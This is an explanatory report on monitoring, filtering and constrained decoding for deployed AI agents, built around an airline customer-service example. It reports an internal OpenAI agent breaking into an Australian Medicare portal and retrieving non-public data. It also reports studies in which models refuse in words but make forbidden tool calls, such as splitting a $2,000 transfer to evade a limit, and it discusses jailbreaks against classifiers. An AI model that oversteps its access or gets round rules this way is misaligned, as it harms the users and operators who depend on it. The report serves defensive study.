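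OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that by October the system had four automated layers before any human response. Layers reduce false alarms. If each layer passed on 10% of the harmless runs it received, independently of the others, only one harmless run in 10,000 would reach a person. But if each passed on 90% of the real failures it received, people would see only 66% of them. A high detection rate for one layer is therefore weak evidence that the whole system detects failures well. The airline could test its own system by planting conversations with known failures in the log and counting how many reach a reviewer.

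An earlier OpenAI monitor reviewed the work of internal coding agents within 30 minutes of completion. IT Brief Australia reports that in five months the monitor covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. That is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 runs, but the actual failure rate is unknown because the monitor may have missed failures. OpenAI also reported that the monitor flagged every conversation that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

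### Delay and what the airline can still undo

How quickly a monitor has to work depends on how long the airline can still repair the damage.

| What the agent did | What the airline can do | How long this works |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled a booking against the policy | Restore the booking and stop the refund | Until it sells the seat or pays the refund |
| Charged a customer twice | Return the money | Indefinitely, but the customer may already have missed another payment |
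| Promised a refund tomorrow | Correct the statement | Until the customer relies on it |
| Showed a booking to the wrong person | Warn the passenger | It cannot make the person forget what they saw |

Delay matters even for reversible mistakes, because a fault keeps producing them until it is fixed. If a new prompt makes the agent wrongly cancel 1% of 10,000 bookings a day, the airline has about four bookings to restore if it finds the fault after an hour, and 700 if it finds it after a week.

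A breach of an Australian government website shows how long detection can take. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June (Australian time) and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

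OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, after reviewing the records of billions of training and evaluation runs. It waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff opened the message almost 36 hours later. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or patient records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and said it should have responded better.

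The logs made it possible to find the breach, but by then the agent had long since retrieved the data, and the agency had spent almost three months unaware of a weakness that others could have used. OpenAI's monitoring at the time did not cover every training run in which a model used tools. Getting the result to someone who can act on it is as much a part of monitoring as detecting the problem, and it accounted for over a third of the total delay.

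OpenAI has since set targets for a faster response. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after detection even if everyone met these targets.

### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

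Once someone decides to intervene, stopping the model can be much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of that decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the wider approach, which combines monitoring with isolated environments and safeguards that block actions.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the system stops a job. A monitor that finds a problem can raise an alert or stop the job directly, depending on the risk. To stop it, the monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software keeps a temporary copy of the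 permissions, which may be out of date. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. Reddy and colleagues made the opposite choice for their gates, which let a call through after an error.

Control Room falls between monitoring and enforcement. It can reliably stop a job, because the model cannot produce more text without permission. But it checks only whether someone has ordered the job to stop, not whether the next action is allowed. The guarantee applies only after that order, so an action that no monitor has flagged goes ahead. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make seven more in 35 seconds, whereas a check before each action could block the first forbidden one.

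OpenAI's monitoring service cannot always stop a conversation between an airline's agent and a customer. Depending on the type of request the airline's software sends to the model, the service can block further output or only send an alert, and it does not cover OpenAI's Chat Completions interface at all. Even an alert that reports a pause confirms only that the service registered a block, not that the agent stopped. OpenAI therefore tells developers to stop sending the agent's actions to their tools, avoid automatic retries and review the changes already made. The airline would then have to check each cancellation in the conversation against the policy and restore the bookings it still can.

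## Filters on what goes in and what comes out

An input filter checks the customer's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's reply before it reaches the customer. Either can block or change the text. An output filter can catch a false promise about a refund before the customer reads it, while monitoring often reveals one only afterward, if at all. A filter can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly, but under most rules about free text it will miss some violations and block some acceptable messages.

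### From word lists to programmable checks

The simplest filter is a list of phrases or patterns. It checks the characters of a message against the list, usually in a fraction of a millisecond. The airline might block every reply that contains both "refund" and "tomorrow". This would stop "your refund will arrive tomorrow", but it would also stop "I can't promise that the refund will arrive tomorrow", and it would miss "you'll have your money back by the morning". *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) used a list of 14 phrases to detect when a model had refused a request. The list classified a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

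A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and returns a probability, such as 0.15 that a message is abusive. The operator chooses the threshold above which the filter blocks. Small classifiers can run on ordinary processors, as in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), where each stage passes its uncertain cases to a slower one. On toxic messages, filtering took 59 milliseconds when the second stage passed on scores between 0.10 and 0.20, and 75 milliseconds when it passed on everything up to 0.30. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that some commercial services don't give developers the probability. Without it, an operator can't work out what a different threshold would have done.

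A language model can also act as the filter by reading a written policy together with the message. The operator can then change the rule by editing the policy, without collecting new examples and retraining a classifier. The model returns a verdict, often with reasons, but this requires an extra model call, which may take seconds if the model reasons at length. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner is a model of this kind. According to *Exstill* (2026), it is slow and costly, so faster classifiers select what it assesses, and it sometimes runs asynchronously. The reply then does not wait for the verdict, so the model monitors the conversation rather than filtering it.

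A probe is a classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It multiplies the activations $a$ by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the result into a probability:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

Running a probe on a model's activations takes almost no extra time, because the model has already computed them. But an airline that rents a model can't read its activations, so it has to rely on whatever probes the developer runs.

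Programmable frameworks combine such checks. With NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, a developer specifies which checks run on the customer's message, on retrieved documents and on the reply, and can script the conversation on certain topics. With Guardrails AI, a developer attaches validators to the input or output. If one fails, the developer can have the software raise an error, repair the text, ask the model again or only record the failure. Depending on that choice, the framework returns the original text, a corrected version, a preset message or an error. A framework takes as long as the checks it calls, or as long as the slowest one if they run in parallel, and is no more accurate than they are.

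### How often a block is right

Suppose that 0.1% of a million messages are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others blocks 950 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones. The share of its blocks that are right is

$$\frac{950}{950+9{,}990} \approx 9\%$$

The model judge in the previous section had the same problem with rare failures, but its false alarms only took up some of a reviewer's time. When a filter raises a false alarm, it turns away a customer, perhaps one who wants to cancel because of a bomb scare at the airport.

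A higher threshold blocks fewer messages of both kinds. Suppose it catches 80% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then blocks 800 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones, so 44% of its blocks are correct, but 200 harmful messages get through instead of 50. Compared with the lower threshold, it misses 150 more harmful messages and wrongly blocks 8,991 fewer harmless ones. The higher threshold is better if a miss does less than about 60 times as much damage as a wrongful block.

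For an airline's refund messages, that ratio may well be below 60. For instructions on making a weapon it is far higher.

### A test of the filter Jev

A November 2026 study by Cognetti and Krishnamachari shows the same trade-off in a complete system. Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI, returns a probability in response to a developer's question, with no explanation. The researchers used it to score how harmful each request was before passing the request to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They took 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and 450 requests from XSTest, which tests for excessive refusals using 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

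| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered (of 720) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 | 3 |
| Input filter, blocking scores of 0.5 or more | 17 | 27 |
| Two input thresholds, with review of some replies | 40 | 10 |
| Input filter, blocking scores of 0.765 or more | 33 | 10 |

In the set-up with two thresholds, Jev blocked requests that scored 0.9 or more and passed those below 0.3. Qwen answered 79 of the requests in between, and Jev scored those replies too. The question "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, but Jev passed the answer because it scored only 0.03. However, Jev blocked 13 replies at this stage, six of them to safe prompts.

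A single, higher threshold did better than those two thresholds with review, refusing the same number of safe prompts and letting fewer harmful ones through. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned all the thresholds in the version with review together, it did slightly better than the single threshold, answering 3.9% of harmful prompts compared with 4.6%. But review did not help on prompts they had kept out of the tuning. For an operator starting out, one carefully chosen threshold seems the better choice.

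The reduction from 527 to 17 is large, but these are counts of answered prompts, not of harmful replies. A prompt counted as answered if the reply reached the user and contained none of the 14 refusal phrases. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered answers to harmful prompts and judged six safe. The target model was also very small, and its replies were limited to 120 tokens, so the study provides little evidence of how much harm the filter would prevent with a stronger model.

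The proportion of blocks that are correct also depends on how many prompts are harmful. Nearly three quarters of the prompts here were, so about 97% of Jev's input blocks were correct. If the error rates stayed the same in traffic with 0.1% harmful messages, only about 1% would be correct. That estimate is too low for ordinary customers, who seldom write sentences designed to sound dangerous, but 97% would be much too high.

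### Messages unlike the test data

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.765 increased the number of unsafe XSTest prompts answered from 15 to 29 of 200, but the number of harmful AdvBench prompts answered rose only from 2 to about 4 of 520. Jev gave the AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.98, so almost any threshold blocks them. An operator who tested only on AdvBench would conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

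A filter's refusal rate can change even on new prompts from the same benchmarks. Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose thresholds on 60% of their prompts so that the filter refused at most 10% of the safe ones. On the remaining prompts, it refused 14% of the safe ones. With so few safe prompts, some of that difference is chance, which is a reason to tune on many more.

Probes also depend on the setting they were trained in. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, built probes that detect attempts to obtain private information the person asking should not have. Whether a disclosure is wrong depends on who receives it. A patient's insurer, for example, needs the policy details but not everything the doctor knows. The weights that identified a violation differed between contexts, and the researchers found no universal set, so a probe that protects medical records might not protect passengers'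 bookings.

### Classifiers at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic filters requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It tests these filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

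That version used one classifier for requests and another for replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced them with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the request. The airline's reply "Yes, by tomorrow" is a false promise only if the customer asked when the refund would arrive, and Jev's review could not have detected that because it checked only the reply. The new classifier checks tokens in batches as the model writes them, so the customer does not have to wait for the complete reply, but may have read the beginning by the time the filter stops the rest.

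Reading both sides of the exchange with a larger classifier took 50% more compute than the first version, so the researchers put another classifier in front that used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one. It passed on roughly 10% of the traffic, so the two stages together used $1/3 + 0.1 \approx 0.43$ times as much compute as running the larger classifier on everything. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself. But, as in OpenAI's layered monitoring, harmful exchanges that it misses never reach the next stage.

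In the final system, the first stage is a probe, and the second combines a probe with a separate classifier. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% more computation. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. At that rate, the filter in the example with a million messages would wrongly block about 500 messages instead of 9,990. If it still caught 95% of the harmful messages, about two thirds of its blocks would be correct.

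Google has developed probes for Gemini that work on a similar principle. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the probe classifies the clear cases, and a second classifier that uses more compute handles those whose probe scores fall between two thresholds. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the second classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues set the blocking threshold for earlier versions of their classifier so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and then measured how many attacks it stopped. This fixes the burden on harmless users in advance, but the level of protection is known only after testing.

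In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in the final system and no universal jailbreak. Testers in a paid programme had also found none in an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme found some. Filters do worse against people who adapt to them, so a filter's success rate against known attacks may not hold for new ones.

Anthropic has accepted many more false alarms where it considers the danger greatest. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but people who worked with biology questions were affected much more. In independent tests described in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the safeguards reduced Fable 5's score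 on the GPQA Diamond science questions from 93% to 56%.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked some requests that were very probably harmless as a safety margin, because a single misuse could be catastrophic. In August it replaced its classifier with one trained on more detailed rules, which reduced the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests in fields such as virology and toxicology still go to the weaker model. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters also kept a wide margin. They produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but Anthropic expected them to trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's.

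Passing a request to another model makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user still gets an answer. Similarly, the airline could replace a doubtful statement about refunds with the approved wording from its policy.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

So far the threshold has been a matter of judgment and testing. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing it so that the average error rate stays below a limit. Mohri and Hashimoto applied it to the claims in a language model's answer in 2024, as *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains. The version studied by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, works as follows:

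1. The operator collects $n$ answers like those the model will give in use. Software splits each answer into separate claims, and someone labels every claim true or false.
2. A scoring program gives each claim a score, for example for how well the airline's written policy supports it.
3. For each answer, the operator finds the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is true. If the answer contains a false claim, this is the highest score that any false claim received.
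4. The operator sorts these $n$ thresholds and takes the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the operator will tolerate. The result is the cut-off $\tau$.
5. In use, the filter removes every claim that scores $\tau$ or less and joins the remaining ones into a reply.

The probability that all the remaining claims are true is then at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee requires the new answer to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, which means that every order of the $n+1$ answers is equally likely. Random draws from the same source satisfy this condition.

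The proof uses the new answer's own lowest safe threshold, which is unknown. Because the answers are exchangeable, this threshold is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions when all the thresholds are sorted. The chance that it is no higher than $\tau$ is therefore at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. When it is no higher than $\tau$, every claim that scores above $\tau$ is true. The guarantee holds even if the scoring program is poor, but the filter then removes more true claims.

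Suppose the airline has nine labelled answers whose lowest safe thresholds are 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35, 0.41, 0.52, 0.64 and 0.88. For an error rate of at most 20%, it takes position $\lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, so the cut-off is 0.64. For at most 10%, it takes position 9, and the cut-off is 0.88. The agent then drafts a reply to an insured customer who is ill:

| Claim in the draft | Score | Cut-off 0.64 | Cut-off 0.88 |
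|---|---|---|---|
| You have travel insurance | 0.95 | Keep | Keep |
| Your insurance covers illness | 0.91 | Keep | Keep |
| The refund will go to your original payment method | 0.78 | Keep | Remove |
| The refund will arrive tomorrow | 0.40 | Remove | Remove |

Both cut-offs remove the false promise, but the stricter one also removes a true and useful statement. For an error rate of at most 5%, the formula gives position 10, but there are only nine answers, so the only safe course is to remove everything. A 5% limit requires at least 19 labelled answers, and a 0.1% limit requires at least 999.

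The guarantee is also an average over the possible sets of held-out answers. With only nine answers, an unlucky set can give a cut-off that is too low. If the answers are independent and no two thresholds tie, the 20% limit in the example has about a one in five chance of producing an actual error rate above 30%. With a few hundred answers, an error rate that high would be very unlikely.

Scoring can be quick. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained only to judge whether a text supports a claim did as well as or better than large models, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

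### When the guarantee fails

A bound that assumes exchangeability can fail when the cases in use differ from the held-out ones. Chen and colleagues set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems and when the target was high. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they removed many more true claims and did not meet it consistently with other models.

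A second test replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, and accuracy dropped sharply as the share of false claims grew. When enough false claims were also added to the held-out answers, the filter met its target again but left many more answers empty. When too few were added, accuracy stayed well below the target, and an operator cannot know in advance how many convincing errors a model will make.

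*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) points out that exchangeability can also break when the operator changes the model's settings, even if the customers and their questions stay the same. The airline would have to label new answers and recalculate the cut-off after every change of model, prompt or settings.

An average can also hide poor results for one group. If 90% of customers write in English and 94% of the replies they receive are free of false claims, but only 54% of replies to other customers are, the overall rate is still 90%. The airline can calculate a separate cut-off for each language, but it needs enough labelled answers in every one. If it also divides customers by fare, route and reason for travel, some groups will soon have fewer than the 19 labelled answers that a 5% limit requires, and it can keep the guarantee for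 those groups only by removing every claim.

An empty answer contains no false claim, so the method counts it as correct. Suppose the filter empties 50 of 100 answers, leaves 45 that are entirely true and leaves 5 with a false claim. The filter meets a 95% target, but one in ten of the answers customers read contains an error. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how often the filter left any claims and how accurate the non-empty answers were. At high targets, the filter removed many true claims with every scoring method they tested.

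A filter of this kind only removes claims, so it cannot supply the correct refund date. If it leaves an empty answer, the airline can treat that as an abstention, where the agent replies that it cannot answer and hands the question to a person. The airline should track the share of abstentions alongside the error rate, since an agent that hands half its questions to a person may not be worth running.

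### A refusal in words and a transfer in fact

These filters all judge text, but an agent also acts. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, the rules of a simulated bank, which prohibited transfers over $1,000 and splitting a larger transfer into parts. They then gave each model the same requests with and without a tool for making transfers.

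Without the tool, Llama never broke the rules in its text, while Mistral broke them in up to 18% of cases, depending on the type of request. With the tool, Llama made or attempted a forbidden transfer in 63% of cases when the request was plain, and in 85% when the request described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral followed the rules on every plain request but broke them in 76% of cases when the transfer was described as an internal adjustment. In one example, a model without the tool refused to move $2,000 because of the limit. With the tool, it announced two separate transactions and made two transfers of $1,000. A filter for abusive or dangerous language would not have flagged the announcement.

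Yu and colleagues observed the refusals and the transfers in different runs, so they compared what a model writes when it can only reply in text with what it does when it can act. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six newer models, and all of them sometimes refused a request in writing while making the forbidden tool call in the same interaction. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its text 266 times and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those cases. In some of them, the model may have made the call before refusing. Prompts that stressed safety reduced the problem considerably, but 219 such cases remained across the six models.

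*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found a similar result with 2,304 prompts. In the worst cases, models made the tool call for 66% of the requests they refused in chat. In four of five models, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring that signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in most of the models, so the weaker signal doesn't fully explain them.

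Training a model to refuse in text only sometimes carries over to its tool calls. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), this training reduced some models' harmful calls without affecting their harmless ones. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of harmless calls fell to 80.7%.

The airline's agent could therefore write "I'm sorry, this fare can't be cancelled" and cancel the booking anyway. An output filter would pass the sentence because it is correct under the policy. Sending the tool call through the same filter would not help much, because `cancel_reservation(reservation_id="Z7GOZK")` is the same text whether or not the booking qualifies for cancellation. A gate on the tool call can check whether it qualifies by looking up the booking record.

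## Limiting which tokens the model can write

Constrained decoding enforces a required format while the model is writing, whereas a filter checks the text afterwards. At each step, software removes every token that would break the format, and the model continues with one of the others. This can make a malformed tool call impossible, while a good prompt only makes one unlikely and a retry can repair one after it occurs.

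Suppose the airline's software requires every decision as a line of JSON, such as

`{"action": "refuse", "reservation_id": "Z7GOZK"}`

The action must be "cancel", "refuse" or "transfer", and the reservation number must be six capital letters or digits. When the action is "cancel", the software calls the cancellation tool.

### One token at a time

The developer writes these requirements as a schema, which lists the permitted fields and values, or as a grammar, which gives rules for building valid texts. Software then compiles the schema or grammar into an automaton or a parser. An automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads characters, which is enough to check for six capital letters or digits. A parser also keeps a stack, a record of the brackets that are still open, so it can handle objects nested to any depth.

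Generation then repeats the following steps, which Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, set out formally:

1. The model computes a probability for every token, as usual.
2. The software finds the tokens that can still lead to a valid output, given the text so far.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
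5. It draws a token.
6. It advances the automaton or parser past that token.

The loop ends when the software draws the token that marks the end of the text, which it allows only when the output is complete. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $\alpha$ is their total probability, an allowed token's probability changes from $p_i$ to

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \sum_{j \in A} p_j$$

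Suppose the model starts a decision by giving a probability of 0.92 to `I`, the beginning of a sentence such as "I'm sorry, this fare can't be cancelled", 0.06 to `{` and 0.02 to `{"`. Only the last two can begin valid JSON, and their total probability, $\alpha$, is 0.08. The software sets the probability of `I` to zero and divides the other two by $\alpha$, which gives $0.06/0.08 = 0.75$ for `{` and $0.02/0.08 = 0.25$ for `{"`.

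Developers call the list of allowed and forbidden tokens a mask, and they call removing the forbidden tokens masking. Masking sets the probability of a forbidden token to zero, which no prompt can do.

### When tokens and symbols do not line up

A grammar's rules apply to symbols, such as a brace, a field name or a number, but a model's tokens often don't begin and end where those symbols do. The token `{"` contains a whole brace and the start of a field name. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `}}`, which closes two nested objects at once. The first brace may be valid while the second is not, because the outer object still lacks a required field. The software has to follow the parser through both braces to decide whether the token is valid.

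A token can also be only part of a symbol. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes the operator `bvand`, starting with the tokens `b` and `v`. The parser cannot advance until the operator is complete, so the lexer, which groups characters into symbols, tracks which operators are still possible.

The simplest program would test every token in the vocabulary at every step, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3. The programs that compute the mask, called engines, avoid most of this work. Once an engine has rejected a token, it can skip all longer tokens that begin with the same characters. It can also work out in advance which symbols each token would produce, then test tokens with the same symbols together. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) uses such an analysis to ignore combinations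 of symbols that the vocabulary cannot produce.

Some engines also work out before generation which tokens are always valid at a given point in the grammar and which never are. During generation, they check only tokens such as `}}`, whose validity depends on the stack. Li, Dong and colleagues remove these checks by calculating in advance which stacks would accept each token. Their method gets the whole mask by reading the stack once per step. It produces the mask up to 700 times faster than earlier methods for programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON.

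Constrained decoding can be faster than ordinary generation. When only one continuation is possible, as in the middle of a field name, the engine can write it without running the model. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured the median time per token for an 8-billion-parameter model filling in tool-call schemas. It was 15.4 milliseconds without constraints, 6.4 with the Guidance engine and 30.3 with the Outlines engine, which also took about 3.5 seconds to compile each schema.

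### The guarantee and its exceptions

If the engine removes exactly the tokens that cannot lead to a valid output, every completed output is valid. This guarantee is proved and holds for any model, prompt and temperature.

But a mask cannot enforce liveness properties, such as the model finishing its output. If the model hits its token limit after `{"action": "cancel", "reserv`, the output is useless even though every token was allowed.

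This may be why masked outputs are not always valid in experiments. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reported that four models with masking produced valid output for 90.8% to 98.0% of mathematics problems. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found rates from 88% to 100% when models wrote their reasoning inside the JSON. Neither paper gives the cause, but long reasoning can use up the available tokens. The airline's decision is short, so a high token limit would prevent the problem as long as the schema also limits spaces.

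The software can also reach a dead end, where it has no token left to draw. Suppose the operator sets it to keep only the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. In the example above, `I` alone exceeds 90%, so the software discards both braces, and then the mask removes `I`. Applying the mask first avoids this. An engine that takes shortcuts can also cause a dead end. Li, Dong and colleagues note that the SynCode engine considers only the first two symbols of each token and therefore lets some invalid tokens through.

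The exception most likely to surprise a developer is a schema feature that the engine does not support. Geng and colleagues collected about 10,000 real schemas in JSON Schema, the standard language for describing JSON data, and tested six engines on most of them in January 2025. They generated one output for each schema an engine accepted. The table shows the share of schemas each engine accepted and the share for which it also produced a valid output.

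| Engine | Tool calls: accepted | Tool calls: valid output | Schemas with 100–500 fields: accepted | Schemas with 100–500 fields: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI's service | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI's figures come from a different model, and many of Outlines' failures were timeouts. Still, the engines clearly handled difficult schemas differently. OpenAI's service rejected most of the large schemas but produced valid output for all it accepted. XGrammar accepted many more, but fewer than half of the resulting outputs were valid.

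On an official test suite with 45 feature categories, XGrammar allowed invalid JSON in 38 categories and failed to compile a schema in 3. Guidance allowed invalid JSON in one category and failed to compile a schema in 25. A rejected schema is inconvenient, but the developer knows about it, whereas a developer whose engine accepts a schema and ignores part of it may rely on a guarantee that does not exist.

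Engines now handle more schemas than they used to, but still not all of them. In *STAGE* (2026), XGrammar compiled 798 of 851 schemas. The other 53 used features it did not support, such as a ban on repeated items in a list. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) compares several decoders on another set of JSON tasks, and only the paper's own method produced valid output every time with all three models. An airline should therefore test its engine on its own schema and keep a validator for the finished output.

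Engines can also be too strict. A common shortcut is to fix the order of the fields, although JSON allows any order. Cao and colleagues prove that an automaton needs at least $2^k$ states to accept $k$ required fields in any order, which is over a million for 20 fields. They avoid needing so many states by recording during generation which fields the model has already written.

Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once instead of writing from left to right. On a benchmark of tool calls, one such model scored 37% when it had to follow a fixed order and 82% when it could choose the order. A constraint that excludes good outputs can therefore greatly lower a model's score, even if everything it allows is valid.

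### The dispute over accuracy

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that strict output formats made models worse at reasoning but could help with classification. This started a long argument among researchers about the cause. A developer who wants JSON usually asks for it in the prompt and also applies a mask, and either could make the reasoning worse.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues blame the mask. They measure its effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At each step, the divergence between the masked and the original distribution is $\log(1/\alpha)$. Over a whole output of $T$ tokens, the expected total is

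$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{\alpha_t}\right]$$

where the average is over the outputs that masking produces. A step at which the model already favours valid tokens adds almost nothing, for example 0.01 when $\alpha$ is 0.99. The first step in the airline example, with an $\alpha$ of 0.08, adds 2.5. The model then has to continue from a beginning that it would rarely have written, and its later choices may suffer.

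To separate the two causes, they tested six models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, got 76.0% right with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt also described the JSON format, and 47.6% when they added the mask. Across the six models, describing the format lowered scores by at most 5.2 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered them by a further 9 to 28.

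Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, ran a similar comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. Across six open models and four formats, asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered them by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 already showed it without masking. Scores for three newer closed models barely fell, or rose, when the prompt asked for a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

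Nguyen and colleagues went further and proved that masking cannot make the correct valid answer less likely. Their proof compares masked and unmasked generation with the same prompt, the same reasoning before the answer and the same required format. It also assumes that the mask permits the correct answer and that no step is a dead end. Masking divides the probability of each token by $\alpha_t$, so for any valid output $y$,

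$$P_{\text{masked}}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_T} \ge P(y)$$

The inequality holds because no $\alpha_t$ is greater than 1.

At temperature zero, masking cannot make a correct, valid output wrong. If the model's output would have been valid without a mask, each of its tokens is allowed and still has the highest score at its step, so the output stays the same.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues derive the same equation, so the two groups agree on the mathematics. Much of their disagreement comes from what they count as a correct answer.

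### How both sides can be right

In the airline example, the model begins with prose 92% of the time and with JSON 8% of the time. Suppose that in prose it works through the booking record before deciding and is right in 90% of cases, but in JSON it has to name the action almost immediately and is right in only 50%. Suppose also that it makes no format errors once it has begun in JSON.

| | Right decision in any form | Right decision in valid JSON |
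|---|---|---|
| Without a mask | 86.8% | 4% |
| With a mask | 50% | 50% |

Masking lowers measured accuracy by 37 points if the tester accepts answers in prose, but raises it by 46 points if only valid JSON counts. It multiplies the probability of a correct valid answer by $1/0.08 = 12.5$, as the proof requires, but also prevents the model from giving correct answers in prose.

The same pattern appeared in tests by Reddy, Walker and colleagues. One model they tested, with 7 billion parameters, solved 68.0% of the MATH500 problems when it answered freely, but it never used the required format. With a mask, it solved 37.8%, and 98% of its outputs were valid.

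Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it is in the required format. In their tests, Gemma 2 9B wrote JSON answers to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and scored 0% without a mask and 86.7% with one. Some gains of this kind depend on strict scoring. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, count JSON as a failure if the model wraps it in the marks that set off computer code, although many programs would remove the marks.

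Scoring does not fully explain why the studies' results differ. Lee and colleagues, like Reddy, Walker and colleagues, gave credit for right answers in the wrong format, but they found a much smaller loss from masking. The two studies used different models and schemas, and nobody has yet determined which of these differences matters. In Geng and colleagues' tests, where the schema had a field for reasoning before the answer, masking raised an 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 80.1% to as much as 83.8%. In *STAGE*, masking lowered the share of Qwen3-4B's outputs that exactly matched the reference, from 38.4% to 34.3%. It is safest for operators to compare results with and without masking on their own tasks.

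The proof also compares masking with no masking, which is not the best alternative. In an example from Özgü and colleagues, a model writes five random binary digits, so each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32. The grammar allows 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. If the software drew whole strings and discarded the invalid ones, each valid string would have a probability of 1/17.

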